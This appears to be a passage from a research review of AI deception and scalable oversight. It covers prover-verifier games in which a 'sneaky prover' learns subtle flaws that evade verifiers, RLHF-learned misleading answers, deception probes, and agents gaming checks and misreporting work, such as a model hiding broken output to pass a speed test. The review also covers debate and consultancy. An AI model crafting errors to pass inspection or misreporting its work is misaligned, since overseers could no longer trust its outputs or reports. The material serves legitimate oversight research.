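Persuasion probably has diminishing returns. By the 2025 estimates, ten times the training compute would raise persuasion from 10.6 points to about 12.2. Adding claims also seems to have diminishing returns, since persuasion in the 2026 study rose with the logarithm of the number of claims. Going from 12 claims to 37 was associated with a gain of about 4 points. If the pattern continued, another 4 points would take about 114 claims in total, or more than eight a minute in a typical 14-minute conversation, which is faster than people can read and absorb them.

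The models' effect on opinions had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 by the time Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, five to ten months later.

Training is the main reason to expect models to become more persuasive. Commercial chatbots aren't usually optimised to change political opinions, and the GPT-4o comparison shows that a change in post-training can matter more than a large increase in size. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the best combination of existing methods would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for their average set-up. A model that can make only so many claims per minute could still choose better ones, and repeated conversations could renew a fading effect. Deception might benefit more than honesty, because a model that has run out of good evidence can invent some, and in the 2026 study inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated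 with persuasion as accurate ones.

Moderate further growth in persuasiveness seems more likely than a hard ceiling or a sudden jump, at least for short political conversations. Technical answers may be different. Twenty extra claims can make a political case look stronger, but every extra step in a false proof is another place where a checker might find the error. A more capable model's advantage in technical answers would probably come from making one mistake that is very hard to find, and opinion ratings can't measure that advantage.

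## Training a model to write wrong solutions that pass inspection

Most of the experiments so far relied on a prompt to make a model deceptive. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) also rewarded a model for writing wrong solutions that a checker accepted. They used grade-school maths problems, so every final answer was either right or wrong. They wanted a model whose correct solutions are easy to check, and they used the deceptive solutions to train the checker.

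The idea comes from interactive proofs, which computer scientists have studied since the 1980s and in which a powerful but untrustworthy prover tries to convince a weak but reliable verifier. Anil and colleagues turned this into a game between neural networks in 2021. Hammond and Adam-Day note in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) that this earlier work used only small models and simple problems. Kirchner and colleagues used language models from the GPT-4 family.

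### Correct solutions that people struggle to check

Kirchner and colleagues first trained a model to write step-by-step solutions, using a program that rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model became much more accurate, but it also began solving each problem in several ways and writing longer solutions. Late in training, its solutions were largely unintelligible, though they still ended in the right answer.

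Human contractors then had 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct. They judged the starting model's solutions reliably, but were slower and less accurate with the trained model's. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers, they made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions.

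The decline was largest on problems that the model often got wrong, where checking matters most. Some of the decline may come from how the researchers chose problems. They kept only those for which a model had produced both right and wrong solutions, and as a model improves, more of these problems are hard ones.

### The helpful prover, the sneaky prover and the verifier

In the game, one large model plays two roles, depending on its prompt. In both roles it should write a solution that the verifier accepts, but the solution should be correct when the model is the helpful prover and wrong when it is the sneaky prover. The sneaky prompt describes the wrong solution as a study aid and contains instructions to include "a subtle flaw" and not point it out.

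The verifier is a smaller model, typically trained with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. It reads one solution at a time, like the judge in consultancy, who hears a single adviser, and scores how likely the solution is to be correct.

Kirchner and colleagues define success by two properties:

- Completeness: the helpful prover's solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts them.
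- Soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

In symbols, let c(x, z) be 1 if solution z gives the right answer to problem x and 0 if it doesn't. Let v(x, z) be the verifier's verdict, from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept). For a helpful prover h and any sneaky prover s, the two properties are:

Completeness: c(x, h(x)) = 1 and v(x, h(x)) = 1 for every x

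Soundness: if c(x, s(x)) = 0, then v(x, s(x)) = 0 for every x and s

Neither property is enough alone. A verifier that rejects everything is perfectly sound, but it also rejects every correct solution. Real models can't satisfy either property completely, so the researchers looked for high accuracy and resistance to a limited set of attacks.

The prover's reward, r(v, q), depends on the verifier's verdict and on whether the solution fits the role. The variable q is 1 for a right answer from the helpful prover or a wrong one from the sneaky prover, and 0 otherwise. The reward should meet two conditions:

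r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all v₁ and v₂

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂

A solution that fits the role always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, more convincing ones get higher rewards.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that completeness and soundness hold at any equilibrium of the game, where the verifier commits to a strategy first and no player can then gain by changing theirs. But the proof assumes that a prover could produce any solution, and training doesn't guarantee an equilibrium. Hammond and Adam-Day show that in the one-message game that inspired this one, an equilibrium need not give a valid proof once some restrictions are relaxed. They argue for allowing the verifier follow-up questions, which should in theory let it check a wider range of problems.

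### One round of training

Each round has two phases:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones for the same problem. In the first round, the wrong ones are the prover's ordinary mistakes. Later rounds add solutions from earlier provers, including sneaky ones.
2. The prover practises both roles against this verifier, which no longer changes, and learns from the rewards.

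Both models then go back to their starting state, and only the verifier's collection of training examples carries over.

OpenAI gives an example problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The father is 45. The wrong solutions below come from sneaky provers in rounds 1 and 3, but the scores are invented to show how the reward works.

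| Solution | Verifier's score | Score minus the average | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right: 3 × 3 = 9, then 5 × 9 = 45 | 1.2 | 1.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Clumsy: 3 × 3 = 9, then 5 × 9 = 36 | −1.5 | −1.7 | −1 | −1 |
| Subtle: 3 × 5 = 15, then 5 × 15 = 75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.7 | +0.7 |

The clumsy solution contains a multiplication error. In the subtle one, every multiplication is correct, but the father's "five times" is wrongly used to calculate Shawna's age.

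The rewards follow the rule that Kirchner and colleagues found most effective. It subtracts the average score for a batch of solutions to give an adjusted score, V′:

- If V′ is above 0 and the solution fits the role, the reward is V′.
- If V′ is above 0 and the solution doesn't fit the role, the reward is −V′.
- If V′ is 0 or below, the reward is −1.

Only the subtle solution earns a positive reward in the sneaky role, so the model learns to write more like it.

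In the next round, the subtle solution joins the verifier's training examples, marked as wrong. When two solutions' scores differ by d, the verifier's training treats the probability that the higher-scoring one is correct as 1/(1 + e^−d). With scores of 1.2 for the correct solution and 0.9 for the subtle one, that probability is only 57%. If training changes the three scores to 1.2, −1.6 and −0.8, it rises to 88%. The average score is now −0.4, so the subtle solution, at −0.8, is below average and earns −1 in the sneaky role, and the prover has to find a different flaw.

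This rule breaks the first condition because a correct but unconvincing solution earns the helpful prover −1, less than the −0.7 for the subtle wrong one. The researchers also tried a rule that follows both conditions more closely, but it trained the verifier less well. They suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could recognise the role instead of finding the error. Under the rule in the table, a small classifier could tell the roles apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but did barely better than chance in the last.

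### How the flaws changed

As the rounds went on, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues checked this with separate attackers, one of which was rewarded only for the verifier's approval, much as RLHF rewards human approval. After the first round, verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size (measured in training compute) withstood every attack within 8,000 training steps, while those a thousandth of its size could still be beaten until round 4.

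The verifier's size also affected the main training. When the verifier was only a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetitive nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because the sneaky prover could more easily predict the verifier's mistakes.

The deceptive solutions also became more coherent. In one early problem, a seller has 120 glasses of lemonade and sells 60% of them, and the task is to find how many are left. The wrong solution contains remarks about the meaning of the word "lemonade" and the seller's relatives before arriving at 40%. By round 3, a solution about sharing the cost of paint has just one mistake. It correctly totals the floor space at 1,150 square feet and uses the right coverage of 400 square feet per gallon, but gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of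 2.875. The painters therefore buy four gallons instead of three and pay $100 each instead of $75.

GPT-4's ratings of small portions of the sneaky solutions fit these examples. The average portion became more valid over the rounds, while the worst portion stayed bad. The flaws had become more local, but GPT-4 could still find them. Progress was uneven, though, since another solution from round 3 depends on November having 11 days.

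Wrong solutions like these can help train models that look for errors. In *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a "sneaky generator" corrupted single steps of a solution while a critic tried to catch the errors. The critic's accuracy on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical reasoning, rose from 70.8% to 77.7%. *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025) describes a related game in which a model must decide whether a critic is pointing out a real error or inventing one. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that training provers to mislead verifiers could also lead to the manipulation of people.

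### What human judges caught

Kirchner and colleagues ran two studies, of very different quality, to test whether training against a small model would also affect how well people could judge the solutions.

| | Main study | Pilot study |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 75, of whom 4 were excluded for guessing | 10 |
| Time limit per solution | 45 seconds | 1 minute |
| Game solutions shown | Helpful prover | Sneaky prover |
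| Presentation | Randomly assigned | Earlier rounds first, over about a month |
| Judges' accuracy in later rounds | Higher | Lower |

The main study collected 15,983 judgements. Judges couldn't use a calculator or scratch paper, and nobody told them whether they had judged correctly. They were faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions from later rounds. The paper shows the accuracies in charts without stating the numbers.

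By the last round, judges did about as well with the helpful prover's solutions as with the starting model's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. So the game let the model improve without the loss of clarity that came from training for correctness alone, but it didn't make solutions clearer than they were before training. The way the researchers selected problems probably makes this result stronger. The helpful prover's remaining problems would have become harder as it improved, yet people judged its solutions more accurately.

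The evidence on the sneaky prover comes only from the pilot. Judges caught a fairly large share of its wrong solutions, but a smaller share in each later round. Together, the two studies suggest that flaws which are harder for a small verifier to catch are also harder for people. If so, developers could use small models as stand-ins for human judges.

However, the researchers call the pilot "potentially flawed". Judges saw the rounds in order, so tiredness could have lowered their accuracy in later rounds. Practice would have raised it and might have hidden some of the decline. The judges may also have become more willing to accept solutions in general, which would lower their accuracy on a set of mostly wrong ones. The abstract presents the two results side by side without this caution, but the result for helpful solutions is much better supported.

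Both studies measured quick inspection. Someone with a calculator and five minutes would probably catch the division error in the paint problem.

### Easy problems with known answers

The training requires problems with known answers, because the rewards depend on whether the prover was right. But people most need help with checking when nobody knows the answer. Kirchner and colleagues hope that clear writing learned on problems with known answers will carry over to problems without them, but they trained on only one set of problems and didn't test this.

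The program also checks only the final answer, so it counts invalid reasoning as correct if the answer is right. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, measured how often this happens on artificial maths problems where a program can check every step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of correct answers came with invalid reasoning. More than half of these solutions had no error of form or arithmetic, and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities. The models were tiny, about the size of GPT-2, and these problems were harder than any in their training. On problems like those in training, correct answers nearly always came with valid reasoning. The 31.6% figure is therefore weak evidence about larger models, but training a verifier only on final answers does not reward it for rejecting such solutions.

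More recent models have played a similar game on harder questions without being trained for it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend wrong answers to 198 graduate-level science questions. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as the verifier, accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers. It accepted 9.1% when Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence, though this increase could be due to chance.

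Haiku seemed worse at catching Sonnet's honest mistakes on the same questions. When Sonnet tried to answer correctly, 47 of its initial answers were wrong, and Haiku accepted 7 of these (14.9%) without a change of answer. The sample is small, but the difference makes sense because honest mistakes are concentrated on hard questions, while the deliberately wrong answers also covered easy ones.

On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, Haiku accepted 32.1% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers and 25.0% of its right ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was right. A stronger verifier, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better when checking GPT-5.5's answers, accepting 36.9% of the wrong initial answers and 73.5% of the right ones. This problem doesn't show up in grade-school maths because a small verifier can usually follow the steps.

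### Separating solving from explaining

Training for clarity also limited how accurate the model became. OpenAI reports that the helpful prover's accuracy improved half as much as that of a model trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the two models' accuracies as 60% and 80%, which would put the starting model at about 40%. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

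Newer models show signs of a similar trade-off. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weak models part of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how often they could finish the problem. Across 12 open models, the more accurate ones tended to be less helpful (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but ranked 11th for helpfulness. However, Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for helpfulness, so an accurate model's reasoning can still be useful to a weaker one.

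Kirchner and colleagues suggested having one model find the answer and another write the explanation. Kim and Lee built a version of this. They first trained a solver only to be correct. A faithful translator then rewrote the solver's work to be easier to check, keeping the same answer. A sneaky translator was given the correct answer and wrote a convincing case for a different one. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, whichever translator wrote them.

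This changes the meaning of completeness. The translator doesn't have to be right every time, but the verifier must accept the solution whenever the translator's answer is right. If the solver is wrong, the faithful translator has to explain a wrong answer, and in the theoretical version of the game it earns more for a convincing explanation, just as the sneaky translator does. In the actual training, Kim and Lee instead deducted points from the faithful translator for an unusually convincing explanation of a wrong answer.

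The system was tested on 1,024 grade-school problems, with Llama-2-7b as the solver and translators and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier. Both models are small and were already old in 2026.

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the accuracy loss almost disappeared. This was expected, since the translator's job is to copy the answer. The 22.3% figure may also make the ordinary game look worse than it is, because that game's prover couldn't reason privately before writing its solution. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could have contributed to the gap.

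It matters more whether the translated solutions are easier to check, but Kim and Lee ran no human study. They do print sample solutions to a problem in which a library lends 42 books one day and three times as many the next, for a total of 168. Before training, the faithful translator included the addition in its solution. After eight rounds, it works out 42 and 126, then answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator shows the same two steps and answers 126. In this example, training shortened the correct solution by removing the step that a reader would need to tell it from the wrong one.

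## Prompted deception compared with misleading answers learned from human approval

OpenAI told its sneaky prover to write wrong solutions and rewarded the ones that passed inspection. A model could also learn to write convincing wrong answers while its developers are trying to get right ones, if people approve answers they can't check and training rewards their approval. The unintended case is hard to study, so researchers have often induced deception on purpose and hoped that their conclusions would apply to it.

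### How approval can reward convincing errors

Suppose a company trains a model to answer questions about long documents, and its raters have three minutes per answer. Training might go like this:

1. The model writes several answers to each question. Some of the wrong ones include a quotation that seems to support them.
2. The raters don't have time to find the quotations in the document, so they approve more of the wrong answers that have one.
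3. A second model learns to predict the raters' approval, and learns that quotations increase it.
4. Training makes the first model write more of what the second one scores highly. It adds quotations to right and wrong answers alike, and invents them when it has none.

When a model learns to give misleading answers from human approval, nobody asks it for a wrong answer, and it doesn't need to know which of its answers are wrong. This is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is meant to measure. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that people can tell an answer that is sourced from one that only looks sourced only if they check.

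The strength of this incentive depends on how well the raters check. If p is the share of answers that are right, a is the share of right answers that raters approve, and f is the share of wrong answers they approve (false acceptance), then:

approval = p · a + (1 − p) · f

If, hypothetically, p is 50%, a is 70% and f is 40%, the approval rate is 55%. Raising the model's accuracy (p) by 10 points would then add 3 points of approval, while raising the approval rate for its wrong answers (f) by 10 points would add 5. The worse the raters are at checking answers, the closer a and f become, and the less approval the model gains by being right.

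*The Polite Liar* (2025), a philosophical paper, describes RLHF as "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient", meaning that nothing in the training pushes a model towards the truth. By this formula, that is true only when raters approve wrong answers as often as right ones.

### Reading questions and programs before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested with real people whether models trained on human approval learn to give misleading answers. They call this effect "U-Sophistry", short for "unintended sophistry", and contrast it with sophistry that researchers induce on purpose.

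| | Reading comprehension | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Model's task | Pick one of two answers about a long passage and argue for it | Write a program for a hard algorithmic problem |
| Model | Llama-2-7B | DeepSeek-Coder-7B |
| Human evaluators | 35 experienced readers | 10 students who knew Python |
| Time limit | 3 minutes | 10 minutes, with the option of running tests |
| How the researchers knew the truth | Answers from readers without a time limit | About 34 tests per problem |

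They trained two versions of the reading model. One learned from a reward model that imitated people's judgements of arguments in this kind of task. The other learned from a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two chatbots.

For the programming task, the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests rather than using human ratings. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. It agreed with human judgements almost as well as people agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

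Training hardly changed how often the models were right, but it did change what people thought of their answers:

| Training reward | Approval | Evaluators' error rate | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

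False acceptance rose by about 24 percentage points for both reading models and 18 for programming. The researchers calculated the rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance after training. If the model's accuracy stayed the same, the figures imply that evaluators also rejected more of its right answers.

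The evaluators put in at least as much effort with the trained model. They spent slightly longer on its programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71% and 76% of evaluators in the two reading experiments and for 90% in programming. With only ten programmers, the programming result is barely significant (p = .049).

Before training, the reading model often undermined its own wrong answers, for example by defending one option at the start and the other at the end. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer about open-access journals because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". Invented statistics were also among the most successful tactics in Yeo and colleagues' experiment, where a prompt had asked for them.

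The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and could pass all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the starting model's passed 58.3%, yet the evaluator caught only the starting model's error.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards were responsible.

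### Disputed training conditions

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that major bugs may account for much of the result. Their full article on ICLR Blogposts, a site linked to a machine-learning conference, describes two problems with the reading experiments.

The reward models never saw the passage during training, so they couldn't reward an answer for being right. In the formula, a and f were about equal. The model answering the questions saw only the opening of each passage, cut from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to fewer than 500. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages contained too little information to determine the answer. The model therefore had to guess most of the time, and its accuracy was about 52% before training with the general reward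 and 50% after.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward, but let both models see the whole passage. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

This is strong evidence that the original reading experiments don't represent normal training. It doesn't show whether normal training makes wrong answers more convincing, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study. False acceptance concerns the 28% of answers that were still wrong, and those could have become more convincing while the model became more accurate. Similarly, when OpenAI trained a model only for correct answers, people became worse at judging its solutions.

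Their replication also changed several things at once. When they shortened the passages again but kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance and they no longer saw it fall while the reward rose. They count this as the absence of reward hacking. Their definition also excludes a model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays flat, although such a model could be learning to persuade.

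*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original team. They say many developers shorten inputs to save computing power, and withholding the passage from the reward model imitates raters who don't have time to read it. They describe the experiment as a "model organism", an artificial example built for study, and argue that the deception was unintended because they neither asked for it nor directly rewarded it.

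The point about raters is reasonable, though even a rater with three minutes can look something up. But it doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model that had to answer. The original paper doesn't mention the shortened passages and describes its training as standard. A commenter on LessWrong notes that later papers cite the original paper as a natural example of misaligned behaviour.

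The programming result is more robust. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short there too, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain the programming model, but they would be "somewhat surprised" if these flaws explained most of the effect. They also accept the general argument about incentives, and say that models in real use have learned to mislead people when companies optimised them for users' feedback.

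### Detectors for one kind of deception and the other

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether the model is being deceptive. Earlier researchers built one that scored an AUROC of 99.3% on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in its prompt. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random bad example above a random good one, so 50% is chance. Wen and colleagues tried an improved version of the probe on their own trained model, and it did little better than chance.

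They conclude that intended and unintended sophistry may be inherently different. A simpler possible explanation is that the model had no internal signal that its programs were wrong, whereas the sleeper agent had learned when to write flawed code. A small model that fails at a hard problem may represent its mistake in the same way as a correct solution, which would leave a deception detector with no difference to detect. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* more cautiously treats a chance-level result as a failure of the detector to transfer, since the model could hold a signal that this detector misses.

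Detectors transfer better when the prompt states the truth. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B scenarios that stated a fact. Some told the model to deceive, and others only gave it a reason to.

| Detector trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Uninstructed deception | Instructed deception | 98.0% |
| Uninstructed deception | Uninstructed deception | 93.4% |
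| Instructed deception | Uninstructed deception | 89.3% |

Detectors trained on instructed deception still worked on uninstructed deception, but less well. They did much worse when they also had to identify the type of deception, recognising only 16% of uninstructed fabrications and 39% of uninstructed omissions. The prompts in the uninstructed cases still contained an incentive, so these results don't directly apply to habits learned from human approval.

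*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studied deception learned from rewards. The prompt gave a model a secret value of 0 or 1, and training rewarded it for telling the truth to an "ally" and lying to a "rival". A detector trained only on ally conversations ranked the rival conversations almost perfectly backwards, with an AUROC of 0.006. In ally conversations, the true value and the answer the model was rewarded for giving were always the same, so the detector could have learned either one. When trained on both kinds of conversation, the detector scored 1.000, so the true value could still be detected.

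Two models that were only instructed to lie produced the same pattern, which suggests that how the deception arose made little difference in this game. But the prompt contained the true value, and the reward was explicitly for lying. Wen and colleagues' detector also scored near chance rather than far below it, so the ambiguity that Jayabahu identified doesn't obviously explain its failure.

### Unprompted misleading in newer models

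Much of the recent evidence comes from AI agents that misreport their own work. *Why do models task game* describes tests of models from 2026, including DeepSeek v4 Pro, on tasks they could appear to finish without finishing them. In one test, the model was told to make a dashboard load in under 150 milliseconds without changing how it looked, and to undo its changes if it failed.

In one run, DeepSeek v4 Pro found an honest improvement that ran in 224 milliseconds and another version that ran in 143, but only 7.7% of the faster version's output matched the original. It wrote in its reasoning that the automatic checks wouldn't compare the output. It then submitted the faster version as ready, with a description that didn't mention the damaged output. This looks like knowing deception, but it occurred in only 2 of 77 runs.

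In other tests, models often misrepresented their work without any sign of a plan to deceive. Their reasoning before a misleading report was typically just "Let me summarize what I've done." DeepSeek v4 Pro sometimes used rough calculations to justify concluding that it might have succeeded. The models that cheated more in such tasks also tended to invent more answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a command that doesn't exist. This may reflect a general tendency to produce whatever looks like success, but nobody has traced it to human approval in particular.

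Training can also change what a model discloses, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. In one run, the training process had access to the model's written reasoning and so put pressure on what it wrote there. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with it became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

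In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the model's reasoning, mentions of hacks appeared there about as often as before, so pressure on the reasoning was probably why they disappeared in the first run. The first run was small and not part of any released model. It also didn't test whether people believed anything false, so it supports only the part of the argument that pressure on the visible signs of bad behaviour can hide the behaviour without reducing it.

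*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) measures how often a model lies separately from how often its lies succeed. Given an incentive to deceive, the starting model lied 51% of the time, and rewarding deception didn't clearly increase this. But fine-tuning on dialogues graded for deception made the lies succeed more often, whichever behaviour the reward was meant to encourage. Similarly, Wen and colleagues' models became more convincing but were wrong about as often as before.

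### When prompted deception is a good stand-in

A reader sees only the text, so an invented statistic should have the same effect whether a prompt or a training reward produced it. Prompted experiments are therefore a reasonable way to study how people react to particular false arguments. They also give researchers control over which claims are false, which is hard to get any other way. But the two kinds of misleading differ in other respects:

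| | Prompted deception | Misleading learned from approval |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the falsehood | The researcher | Nobody, if it starts as a mistake |
| Does the model represent it as false? | Often | Sometimes, and often it is unclear |
| How long is the text optimised against people? | Usually not at all, beyond picking the best texts | Throughout training, against their predicted approval |
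| How common are the errors? | The researcher decides | It depends on how often the model is wrong |

The second difference is not sharp. Danry and colleagues had GPT-3 complete "This is TRUE because…" for both true and false headlines, so even a prompted model may have had no internal record that it was arguing for a falsehood.

Treating the results of prompted tests as the rate at which ordinary chatbots mislead people overstates the danger. If half of a persuader's answers are wrong and people accept 45% of those, more than a fifth of all its answers will mislead them. If an ordinary model is wrong 4% of the time and people accept 70% of its errors, fewer than 3% will. Prompts to deceive also produce more blatant deception than models tend to produce without them. On Luikham's scenarios, an AI judge gave uninstructed replies an average of 6 out of 100 for fabrication and 50 for omission,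 compared with 93 for fabrication and 80 for omission when the prompt asked for them.

Experiments with prompted deception can understate how convincing each error is. A prompted model usually hasn't been trained against the people it is trying to mislead. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the sounder of their two, training against a rough imitation of human checking raised false acceptance by 18 points. Real mistakes can also be harder to catch than assigned ones because they cluster on hard questions, as they seemed to when Claude Haiku 4.5 checked Claude Sonnet 4.6's science answers.

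Prompted tests also give lower results when models refuse to deceive, as GPT-5.2 did in the conspiracy experiments. A model that doesn't recognise its own mistake has no instruction to refuse, and will defend its answer as it would a correct one.

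## Judging an adviser assigned to argue for the wrong answer

People who check a model's answer often have nobody to question except the model that gave it. Researchers imitate this situation with consultancy, a set-up that Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. It works like this:

1. A judge sees a question with two possible answers, but lacks the information or skill to choose between them.
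2. The researchers assign an adviser at random to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The judge doesn't know which.
3. The judge questions the adviser, then picks an answer.

Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which people also rate answers from a single source and may be unable to check them.

### Why the average hides the important figure

Suppose the adviser is honest in half the cases, and judges are right 95% of the time when the adviser is honest and 55% of the time when the adviser is dishonest. They accept 45% of the dishonest adviser's wrong answers, even though their overall accuracy is a respectable-sounding 75%.

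| Judges | Accuracy with an honest adviser | Accuracy with a dishonest adviser | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily misled | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| Equally accurate either way | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Agree with every adviser | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The average is still useful for measuring whether advisers do better by arguing for the truth. In the first row, advisers win 95% of the time when they argue for the truth and 45% when they argue against it, a difference of 50 points. In the second row, they win 75% and 25% of the time, also a difference of 50 points. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) scores set-ups by a difference of this kind. Two set-ups can therefore give honest advisers the same advantage even though judges accept far more wrong answers in one than in the other.

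### Adding an opponent

In debate, a second adviser argues for the other answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The judge can rely on an opponent who knows the subject and has a reason to expose a lie, instead of having to think of the question that would expose it, as in consultancy. Debate favours the truth if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

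Early tests were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds to answer two-choice questions about long stories, mostly science fiction. Everyone could see the story. Some workers also saw short extracts, and others saw the extracts plus a written argument for each answer. On about half the questions, those with the most tempting wrong answers, extracts raised accuracy from 68.0% to 73.3%, but adding arguments brought no further gain, with accuracy at 71.7%.

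The same team then added counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). The 16 judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with arguments and 72.2% with counter-arguments as well. These differences could be due to chance. Neither experiment gave judges a single adviser, so they can't show whether debate is better than consultancy, or how judges fare when their only adviser is dishonest.

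### Debates about a hidden story

Michael and colleagues used questions from the same collection but hid the story from the judge. The advisers had read it and could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Nineteen people, including twelve members of New York University's debate team, took turns as advisers and judges. In some sessions GPT-4 was the adviser instead.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the newer GPT-4-Turbo for all the advisers. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers kept the one that a model rated most persuasive. Twenty-one people made 953 judgements on 47 questions. People who had neither the story nor an adviser got 60% right.

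| Advisers | Consultancy | Debate | Consultancy when the adviser was dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | 74% | 84% | 60% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 80% | 78% | 87% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 78% | 88% | Below 78%, shown only in a chart |

Judges did much worse with dishonest human consultants than with honest ones. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. If the two assignments were about equally common, the overall average implies that judges were right about 88% of the time with honest consultants.

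With GPT-4 the gap was reversed, and judges were right more often when it was dishonest (87%) than when it was honest (74%). Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could catch GPT-4 lying because it lied clumsily, but had no such clear signal when it was honest. GPT-4-Turbo was harder to catch, and Khan and colleagues report that dishonest consultants caused the low accuracy in consultancy. Because accuracy averaged 78% across honest and dishonest consultants and cannot exceed 100% for either, judges must have been right between 56% and 78% of the time when the consultant was dishonest.

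In tests with AI judges, Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the advisers were. Selecting more persuasive arguments made judges less accurate in consultancy, because the arguments for wrong answers improved more than the arguments for right ones. In debate, it made judges more accurate. All the models date from 2023 or earlier. If the pattern holds for newer ones, a judge with a single adviser will do worse as models become more persuasive.

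The difference between human debate and human consultancy is only just significant (p = .04), and the comparison wasn't fully controlled. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but didn't develop consultancy until June, and the group of participants changed in between. Khan and colleagues found about the same 10-point advantage for debate with stronger statistical evidence, so the advantage is probably real for this kind of task.

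### Why questioning the adviser often fails

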